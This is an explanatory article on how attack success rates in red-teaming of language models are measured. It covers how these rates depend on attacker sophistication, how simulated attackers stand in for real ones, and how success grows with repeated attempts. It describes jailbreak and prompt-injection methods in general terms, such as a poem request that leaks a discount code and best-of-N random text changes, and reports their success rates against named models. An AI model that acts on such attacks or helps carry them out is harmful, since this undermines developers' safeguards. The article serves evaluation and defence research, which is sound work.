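# How attack success depends on the attacker's sophistication, and whether simulated attackers stand in for human ones

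## What is an attack success rate, and what is a simulated attacker?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks on an AI system that succeed. It is the usual summary of a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), 66 reported an ASR. Most of the systems attacked are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or AI agents built on these models, which read web pages and email and run code for a user. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but some ways of asking still get the model to comply.

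The attack success rate depends on who attacks. A volunteer with a free half-hour and a program that tries a hundred thousand variations overnight will probably have very different success rates against the same system. Both are simulated attackers, meaning anything that stands in for a real attacker in a test. A real attacker is a person or group that attacks a deployed system without permission and for its own ends. Developers can't arrange for real attackers to take part in a test, so they use simulated ones and hope that the results carry over.

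### How testers score an attack

Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to give out the staff discount code, and a tester tries to get the code from it. The chatbot is the target, meaning the AI system under attack. Getting the code is the attack objective, the one specific thing the attacker tries to make the target do. The tester first asks for the code outright, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks for a poem about the shop's discounts, and the chatbot includes the code in the poem. A judge, which can be a person, a model or a rule, decides whether each of these two attempts succeeded. Here, a simple rule that searches each reply for the code is enough. It marks the first attempt as a failure and the second as a success.

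The request for a poem was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. If the same trick also got the chatbot to break most of its other rules, with little change in the wording, it would be a universal jailbreak. Prompt injection works differently. There the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, for example a customer review containing an order to recommend a rival shop, and the user who sent the agent to read the reviews may never notice. (Some researchers also apply the term to a user's own message when it tries to override the developer's instructions. In the narrower usage that is just a jailbreak.)

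Most objectives have no code to search for. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to write fake news, produces a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count this as a success. A human reader might well count it as a failure, since the headline wouldn't fool anyone. The papers in their review mostly used trained classifiers and language models prompted to act as judges, and less often used phrase matching or human judges. The choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer.

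An ASR also depends on whether the target includes the safeguards around the model. Many developers now run the main model with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Because the rates with and without a classifier can differ almost twentyfold, an ASR is hard to interpret unless the tester says which setup was attacked.

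A yes-or-no verdict also hides how severe a jailbreak is. An ordinary ASR counts each jailbreak as one success, whether it unlocks only minor misbehaviour or a wide range of dangerous help. Because jailbreaks differ in this way, Anthropic drafted a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in 2026.

### Two rates from one log

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the ASR as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and then object that the name misleads, because published rates generally count objectives achieved and not individual attacks that worked. The two ways of counting are:

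- ASR per attempt: successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- ASR per objective: objectives achieved at least once divided by all objectives.

Say the shop's tester draws up five objectives and makes ten attempts at each.

| Objective | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the discount code | 10 | 1 (the 4th) |
| Name the shop's supplier | 10 | 2 (the 3rd and 9th) |
| Recommend a rival shop | 10 | 1 (the 7th) |
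| Promise a refund against policy | 10 | 1 (the 10th) |
| Insult the customer | 10 | 0 |

Five of the fifty attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 10%. The tester achieved four of the five objectives, so the ASR per objective is 80%. Both figures are correct, but a shopkeeper who heard only one would badly misjudge the other.

If the tester stops after five attempts at each objective, the rate per attempt barely changes, at two successes in twenty-five, or 8%, but the rate per objective halves to 40%. A rate per objective is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, so careful studies report ASR@k, the share of objectives achieved at least once within k attempts. The rate per objective also depends on how the successes are spread. If all five successes in the full fifty attempts had been on the discount code, the rate per attempt would still be 10%, but the rate per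 objective would be 20%.

Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker's budget, meaning the attempts, time, money and computing power they can use. An attacker who can retry freely and needs to succeed only once should look at the rate per objective, while one who risks losing the account with every failed attempt has more reason to care about the rate per attempt.

The same gap appears in published results. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested a handful of machine-made prompts on 388 harmful objectives. Against Google's PaLM 2, no single prompt succeeded on more than 36.1% of them, but the rate was 66% when the researchers counted an objective as achieved if any of four prompts worked. Each prompt already had several chances, because they sampled eight replies from PaLM 2 and accepted any one that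 complied. Against Anthropic's Claude 2, counting success across prompts raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.1%. Extra tries help much more when different prompts succeed on different objectives than when nearly everything fails.

Recent tests include so many attempts that the two counts can differ greatly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 objectives with hundreds of thousands of attempts, or dozens per objective. Anthropic's own red-teaming of its newer classifiers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. As a rate per attempt, that is practically zero. But a universal jailbreak would also have counted as a single discovery, even though it would have let an attacker achieve a great many objectives.

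### The kinds of simulated attacker

Systematic red-teaming of language models is only a few years old. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier judge whether the answers were offensive. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of half a million questions. When reinforcement learning rewarded the attacking model for drawing offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, who talked with Anthropic's models and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers reported success about 35% of the time, but reviewers who reread a sample of the transcripts often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. In 2023 Zou and colleagues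 automated the search for attack prompts. Their algorithm found prompts that worked on small open models and also on several commercial models whose internals it could not access.

These lines of work led to today's main kinds of simulated attacker, apart from the simplest, which is a fixed set of prompts. A fixed set costs little to run and gives every target the same test, but it can't react to what the target does, so it may make the target look safer than it is. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found, using fixed prompts, that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it less toxic. When crowdworkers attacked the same sort of model in live conversation, the researchers saw no discernible difference from a model without those instructions. They suspected that the fixed prompts had been less hostile than the crowdworkers' attacks.

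A search algorithm starts from some text, tries changes, scores them and keeps those that bring the attack closer to success. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that such methods often need access to the model's internals, take a great many queries and transfer poorly to new models.

Language models are now the most active kind of simulated attacker. They write ordinary prose, read the target's reply and try again. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) turned commercial models into attackers meant to mimic human red-teamers, and the best of them achieved an ASR of 97.5% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. That figure is the share of objectives achieved, with many tries allowed for each. The study needed separate judges because an attacking model that graded its own work overcounted its successes.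 OpenAI trained another attacking model, GPT-Red, at very large scale against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks as the old ones stopped working.

All of these are automated attackers, since no person chooses each step. Human red-teamers are people who attack with permission: employees, contractors, contestants and bounty hunters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. They found participants ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks, with either fixed payments or prize money. Averages can mislead even within one exercise. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

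Organisers' choices shape both human and automated attackers. Feffer and colleagues also ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the instructions. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined the harm explicitly. An ASR may therefore reflect the attacker's instructions as well as the target's defences.

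### From simulated attackers to real ones

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Researchers run a trial to learn about patients who are not in it, and an ASR likewise serves as an estimate of something outside the test. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, it is mainly an estimate of what real attackers would achieve. Estimating this from an automated attacker's results usually takes two separate inferences, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

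One use of automated attackers is to infer what skilled human red-teamers would find. Kritz and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that their automated attacker's 97.5% success rate matches that of expert humans. Equal rates alone are weak support, since two attackers can each achieve 40% of the objectives with no overlap. The study by Perez and colleagues shows how this can happen. Of the questions from their most successful attacker, 78% contained the word "invisible", because the model repeatedly exploited one weakness. Of the questions from human adversaries in an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the models trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that manual and automated red-teaming are complementary.

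Automated attackers can also do better than people, in which case their results overestimate what people would find. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants had. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated attacker that got through Anthropic's classifiers after more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one full success.

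The other inference runs from human red-teamers to real attackers. It looks safer than it is because both groups are people. Organisers set red-teamers' objectives, pay them and often restrict what they may try. Some crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues filled in the same template repeatedly, which can raise hourly pay but is unlike the behaviour of someone who wants a harmful answer that works. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, list what a tester needs to know to make a test realistic, including how many malicious users there are, what they want, what computing power they have and whether they can query the model repeatedly. They add that a company can ban users and patch its product, so an attack that needs unlimited undisguised queries may never work outside a laboratory.

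Real attackers can use automated attackers too, and Kritz and colleagues warn that malicious users could leave the jailbreaking to a language model. A test with the same kind of program would represent such an attacker directly, without relying on human red-teamers, provided that its objectives, access and budget matched the attacker's. Those conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI meant GPT-Red's working conditions to represent a realistic attacker. It may alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and may query the target only a limited number of times. But after a query it sometimes received the full record of what the target had done, and often the probabilities the target had assigned to each piece of text. An outsider attacking a commercial product would seldom see this information.

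## How can an attacker's sophistication be measured?

Calling one attacker more sophisticated than another can mean several things. At least seven differences between attackers affect how often they succeed against an AI system:

- Attempts: how many tries the attacker gets before running out of accounts, patience or permitted queries.
- Time: how long the attacker can keep working on the problem.
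- Money and computing power: what the attacker can spend on accounts, helpers and machines.
- Skill: how much experience the attacker has of breaking AI systems.
- Subject expertise: knowledge of the field that the objective belongs to, such as chemistry or banking. An expert can ask more precise questions and notice when the target gives a wrong answer.
- Access to the target's internals: what the attacker can see or change besides the replies. The fullest access is to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.
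- Knowledge of the defence: what the attacker knows about the safeguards. This helps with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted in response to the particular defence.

### Two attackers whom no single scale can rank

Two people want the discount code from the shop's chatbot. One is a former employee who helped set up its filter and remembers which phrasings the filter misses. This person has never attacked a language model and has only one account and a free evening. The other is a stranger who knows nothing about the shop but has jailbroken many chatbots and has a program that can send ten thousand messages over a week.

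The former employee knows more about the defence and has more subject expertise, since someone who used to work there can tell a real code from one the chatbot made up. The stranger has more attempts, time, computing power and skill. Neither attacker dominates the other, because dominating means being at least as strong in every respect and stronger in at least one.

Whether the former employee or the stranger with the program is more dangerous depends on the shop. If the chatbot locks out anyone who sends ten suspicious messages, the stranger's program is nearly useless, while the former employee may need only two or three messages. If the shop has replaced the filter since the employee left, the employee's knowledge is out of date and the program has the better chance. A single sophistication score must rank one attacker above the other, so it will be wrong for one of these shops.

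Combining the seven dimensions into one score requires deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of another, such as how many weeks of work make up for not having an expert, and the right weights vary with the target. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning in systems such as autonomous vehicles, ran into this problem. It concluded that no single value could represent an attacker's effort and that users have to interpret four values individually.

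Single scales of sophistication exist anyway, because buyers and regulators who are told a product is secure will want to know which attackers it is secure against, and they prefer a short answer.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of IT products, such as smartcards and office printers. An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and rates each successful attack by its attack potential, which is the effort someone would need to carry it out. An attack success rate (ASR), by contrast, measures how often a given attacker's attacks succeed.

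Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several different fields 8 |
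| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few individuals have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond that. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and gives it no score.

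In the 2022 edition, a total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The easiest successful attack sets a product's rating, so one is enough to fail it. For example, if a developer claims resistance to attackers of High potential and the evaluator finds an attack worth 21 points, the product fails, however many other attacks it withstood. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of the parallel international standard, but Combitech's *Current certifications* lists 2026-numbered certificates that evaluators issued under the 2022 methodology.

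Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an example from a public jailbreaking contest, in which red-teamers tried to get a chatbot protected by an early set of safeguard classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none needed fewer than 33.

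Nobody has officially rated this attack, but the table allows a rough estimate. Fifty hours is a little over a week of full-time work, which is worth 2 points. Treating the four as experts adds 6. They were outsiders with public knowledge and, presumably, ordinary computers, so those factors add nothing. Their window was unlimited and also adds nothing, because Anthropic had invited them to attack and they had no reason to fear detection. The total is 8, which falls in the lowest band even though only about 1% of those 339 people managed the attack.

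The same attack gets a higher rating in other settings. A company that sells access to a chatbot can notice an attacker and close the account, so an attack that needs more than a day of access but less than a month has a moderate window. The challenge also gave red-teamers a grader that scored their answers. A real attacker would have no grader and might need a chemist to check the answers, which would raise the expertise level to experts in several fields.

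| Factor | Public challenge | Commercial product | Commercial product, with a chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 (Basic) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) | 14 (Moderate) |

So one attack can fall into any of three bands, depending on assumptions about its surroundings. The band is also sensitive to elapsed time. The fastest red-teamer took 33 hours, which fits into a working week. Using that figure, elapsed time adds only 1 point, and the last total drops back to Enhanced-Basic.

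Common Criteria warns that nobody has proved the point values mathematically and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. Its own PIN-guessing example gives a total of 1 where the table gives 2, and rates that total below Basic although Basic starts at 0. The factors can also substitute for one another. Expertise or better equipment can save time, and once an attack tool is free online, a layman can do what used to take an expert.

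It helps to rate finding an attack separately from using it. Smartcard evaluators do this on a scale described by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. More than four months spent finding an attack is worth 6 points, and more than four months spent exploiting it is worth 10. A similar split would suit universal jailbreaks, which may take one person weeks to find and others much less time to reuse. Reuse can still take work, though. In Anthropic's challenge, even red-teamers who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last.

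People are starting to apply the Common Criteria approach to AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes a proposed attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition, mainly for uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. A table for chatbot attacks would need different values, at least for the window of opportunity, because the attacker uses up accounts and queries rather than copies of a device.

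### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, took a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to stop people from stealing an AI company's models. It classifies whole operations by their resources. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused the same five categories of operational capacity (OC) for the theft of research ideas:

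| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional experience in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no prior access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no prior access (except for insiders) |
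| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

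RAND presents the categories as a deliberate simplification. Each category includes all the capacities of those below it, so people, time, money and infrastructure increase together. The table therefore has no row for attackers whose skill and money don't match, such as a highly skilled attacker without money or a wealthy amateur.

Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and attack expertise than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND's researchers put both into OC3 because a robust defence against either needs a comparable investment, although the defensive measures only partly overlap. This grouping is sensible for setting a security budget, but a tester can't tell from "OC3" alone which of two very different attackers to simulate.

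Attackers' budgets are harder to compare than the table suggests. An attack tool that costs half a million dollars to develop may cost a state almost nothing to reuse, and RAND notes that state-backed groups routinely build capabilities for repeated use. A state-backed operation can therefore be much stronger than its own budget implies.

How much sophistication matters also depends on the kind of attack. RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights was for each category of attacker. By these ratings, eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered some methods of stealing research ideas feasible even for amateurs, such as exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes. All of these scores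 are expert judgements, not measured success rates, and in the 2024 study the experts agreed less about the most capable attackers than about the rest.

The scale applies only loosely to jailbreaks. RAND's study covers theft and leaves out misuse of a model through its normal interface, where the attacker doesn't need to break in because the service is open to the public. The four people who completed Anthropic's challenge needed about as much working time as an OC1 or OC2 operation. With the same effort, an outsider would probably make much less progress against a well-guarded data centre.

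### Novices, experts and states in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. These frameworks also describe categories of attackers, usually in words rather than numbers. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* mentions three broad groups.

The least capable attackers are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's most powerful models at the time could already help such people significantly with chemical or biological weapons, so the company kept classifiers and other protections on those models. The next level is "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic worries that a future model could help them cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It addresses state-sponsored groups in a separate red-teaming goal, which is to stay ahead of states with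 large teams devoted to bypassing its safeguards.

Anthropic doesn't specify hours, budgets or headcounts for these groups, so an outsider can't check whether a given red-teaming exercise matched the strength of a "moderately resourced" team. RAND's categories describe the attackers less precisely but are much easier to test against.

The line between novices and experts here also mostly concerns what people know about weapons, not how skilled they are at jailbreaking. Someone who knows no chemistry may be an excellent jailbreaker, or may copy a published jailbreak. In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat, since it expected novices to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. An expert may lack only one or two pieces of information and need a much narrower jailbreak, so more expertise in the subject can lower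 the skill that the attack itself requires. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a small amount of help is enough.

Anthropic wrote in the roadmap that it might in future face attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounty and other methods can simulate. Its goal for January 2027 was a largely automated red-teaming method that outperforms the hundreds of bounty participants combined. Reaching that goal would be useful, but the method could find more than the participants do and still miss what a state would find.

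### Stand-ins for sophistication

Few experiments measure sophistication directly. Researchers report something easier to count and let it stand in for the rest.

For human attackers, the measure is often hours of work. In a study before the public challenge, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that worked on most of the questions at an unguarded model's level of detail. That is about seven hours per person invited, and nobody finished the later challenge in under 33. The two tests used different classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a large total of hours may include very few people who worked long enough to succeed. Such a group has no equivalent of a real attacker who works on one target for months.

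The 50-hour average from the challenge has a different weakness because it includes only the four who succeeded. It shows roughly how long the attack takes someone who turns out to be good at it. Most of the other 335 might have needed far longer, or might never have succeeded.

Prize money can also stand in for effort. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and calculated that the top prize pays a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour if the work takes 50 hours. That rate assumes the red-teamer succeeds. If the chance of success were 4 in 339, as in the challenge, the same work would earn about $6 an hour on average. An unclaimed prize may mean that the jailbreak is hard to find, or only that the people who could find it had better-paid work. Prize money also can't represent the motivation of someone who wants the harmful answer itself and doesn't care about the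 money.

When one language model attacks another, researchers usually estimate the attacker's sophistication from its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They treat the difference between the attacker's and target's scores as the capability gap, and several have studied how attack success changes with it. A benchmark score is easy to obtain and puts many models on one scale, but it measures general ability, and a model that does well on exam questions may still refuse to attack. The score also doesn't account for training specifically in attacking, such as OpenAI gave GPT-Red, or for the attacker's instructions. Feffer and colleagues got different success rates from the same attacking model by changing only its instructions, a difference no one could have predicted from its benchmark score.

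### Success as a function of several variables

An ASR is therefore best thought of as a function with many inputs:

ASR = f(attempts, time, resources, skill, subject expertise, access, knowledge of the defence)

The function changes with the target, the set of objectives and the judge. A published curve usually shows how the ASR changes with one input, such as the number of attempts, with the others fixed at whatever values the experimenters chose. Comparisons between groups of people often don't isolate a single input. A study that compares "experts" with "novices" may vary skill, patience and knowledge of the defence together, so readers can't tell which of them made the difference.

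The two people after the discount code would produce very different curves. The former employee's success rate might jump within the first three attempts and then stay flat, because someone who knows only a few gaps in the filter soon runs out of ideas. The stranger's might stay near zero for hundreds of attempts and then climb past the former employee's. The former employee would then rank higher in a test that stopped at ten attempts but lower in one that stopped at ten thousand. You couldn't tell from either curve what would happen if the former employee told the stranger which phrasings the filter misses. To find that out, a tester would have to vary the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge of the defence together.

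## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

Of all the things an attacker can have more of, attempts are the easiest to study, because the tester only has to keep going. Suppose that each attempt at one objective succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker achieves the objective unless every attempt fails:

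ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the shop's chatbot gives away the discount code on 1% of attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting it within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and more than 99.99% within 1,000. Each attempt multiplies the chance of complete failure by 0.99, so that chance shrinks exponentially. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of getting the code and 3/p for a 95% chance. When p is one in 10,000, the attacker needs about 7,000 and 30,000 attempts respectively, which is too many for most people but feasible for a program.

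The formula describes an attacker who keeps trying and learns nothing. If the attacker learns from refusals, p rises, and if they lose their account after ten suspicious messages, p is zero from then on. Repeating the same message to a chatbot that always gives the same reply amounts to a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore requires something to vary between attempts for any multi-attempt figure, either in how the attacker writes the prompt or in how the target or its defences respond. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments. This is a weak check, though, since a hundred differently worded refusals would pass it.

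### Getting a whole curve from one log

After five of the ten attempts at each objective, the shop's tester had a rate per objective of 40%. That figure partly reflects luck in the order of the attempts. The tester got the discount code on the 4th attempt, but could as easily have got it on the 8th.

A standard formula removes this luck by averaging over every possible order. If M attempts at an objective include s successes, the chance that k attempts picked at random include at least one success is 1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the three objectives with one success in ten attempts, the chance with five attempts is 50%. For the supplier's name, with two successes, it is 78%, and for insulting the customer, with none, it is zero. The average over the five objectives is 46%, which is a better estimate of ASR@5 than the 40% from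 the order in the log.

The same log gives the expected position of the first success, (M + 1)/(s + 1), which is 5.5 attempts for the discount code and 3.7 for the supplier's name. But neither formula works for more attempts than the tester made.

### Why the average grows more slowly than any one objective

To get ASR@k for a whole test, a tester applies the formula to each objective and averages the results. Applying the formula once to the average p overestimates ASR@k whenever the objectives differ in difficulty.

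Two chatbots with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASRs after more attempts. Suppose each is tested on ten objectives. For the first chatbot, every objective has a p of 5%. For the second, one objective has a p of 50% and the other nine are impossible. Both have an average p of 5%, so both have an ASR@1 of 5%. After ten attempts at each objective, the first has an ASR of 40% and the second 10%. After a hundred, the first has reached 99%, but the second is still at 10% because the attacker had almost certainly achieved the one possible objective by the tenth attempt and can't achieve the others.

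Real tests fall somewhere between these two chatbots. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a program to make small random changes to the text, such as to its capitalisation. For each request, the program kept sending altered versions until the model complied or had received 10,000 of them. This attack takes almost no skill. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once with the unaltered text. With random changes, its ASR@100 was 41% and its ASR@10,000 was 78%. The ASR@10,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 89%.

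The changes mattered because they made the attempts different from one another. Within 500 attempts, changing the request achieved 3.5 to 22 times as many objectives as repeating the plain request, depending on the model. When the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the models' replies, repeating the plain request gained almost nothing. Success was still partly luck, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

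Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill with more attempts, though they may need many more. When Hughes and colleagues combined the random changes with a cleverer jailbreak technique, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach an ASR of 74% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For most of the models, the ASR followed a power law:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

When the ASR is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of objectives not yet achieved. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so that factor is roughly two. If all 159 objectives had been equally hard, an ASR of 41% after 100 attempts would have risen to 99.5% after 1,000. Under the power law, it would rise to about 62%.

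The average follows a much slower power law, even though each objective should follow the exponential formula. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that the individual objectives do behave exponentially. The power law comes from how many very hard objectives there are.

For example, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the objectives. After k attempts, the attacker has probably achieved every objective with a p well above 1/k, so those left are mostly the ones with a p below about 1/k. Because p is evenly spread, these make up about 1/k of all objectives (the exact share remaining is 1/(k + 1)). So about 10% remain after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. This is a power law with b = 1, even though the chance that any single objective remains unachieved falls exponentially with the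 number of attempts.

With more hard objectives, the average grows more slowly. If the share of objectives with a p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the share not yet achieved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the hardest objectives show this pattern. They found this pattern in the success rates of several commercial models. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every objective for that model within the budget, so there were no very hard objectives to slow the average.

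An average curve can therefore mislead an attacker who needs one specific answer, because that objective's own p may be far above or below the average. An attacker who would accept any of the 159 answers will probably get one soon.

### Is it really a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the curve isn't a power law. Biroli attacked small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) with up to 400 harmful prompts, making 10,000 attempts per prompt on two of the models. Under a power law, b would stay constant along the curve, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution across prompts. Extremely hard prompts are therefore rarer than a power law requires, and the curve falls faster as the number of attempts grows.

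Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of prompts in a test. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the others, the curve follows that prompt's exponential. This seems to have happened with Llama 3 8B. A larger test set would probably contain harder prompts and postpone the change, so a steep rise near 100% may be due more to the test set than to the model.

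The judge's mistakes also matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in a thousand as a success, then after 1,000 attempts at each objective, it will have credited 63% of the objectives to an attacker who achieved none of them. To deal with this, Hughes and colleagues manually reviewed every output that their automated judge had flagged.

Biroli used automated judges, then had people check a sample of 500 replies. On one model, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Changing the judge also moved the point at which the hardest prompt takes over on that model, from about 100 attempts to an estimated 20,000. The drift in b appeared under both judges, so it is probably real, but the success rates aren't rates of actual harm.

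### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, tested several models with 1, 10 and 100 attempts in late 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the test, which measures whether an attacker can get an AI agent with tools to do something harmful, such as leak confidential data or make an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest among thousands of expert red-teamers, choosing those that had worked against several models.

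The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Willison (2025) transcribed these figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* from a chart Anthropic published at the model's launch. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures and names Gray Swan's benchmark as their source.

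If every scenario in the test had been equally hard, with a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured ASR was close to 38% after ten attempts but far below 99% after a hundred.

The fit is almost perfect if we assume instead that 63% of the scenarios break with a probability of 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% never break. The predicted rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%. However, the data don't support the conclusion that Opus 4.5 is immune in 37% of the scenarios.

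A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a very small p from zero. Suppose each attempt on the other 37% of scenarios has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The predicted ASR after a hundred attempts then rises only from 63.0% to 63.3%, which is too small a difference to notice. After 10,000 attempts, it would be 86%, compared with 63% if those scenarios were truly unbreakable.

The fit also has two adjustable numbers and only three results to match, so a close match is weak evidence. The two-group assumption should also work for the other models in the chart, so their results provide a further test. The last two columns below give the ASR that each assumption predicts for ten attempts. The two-group prediction uses each model's rates at 1 and 100 attempts.

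| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | Predicted ASR@10, all equally hard | Predicted ASR@10, some never break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | 71% |
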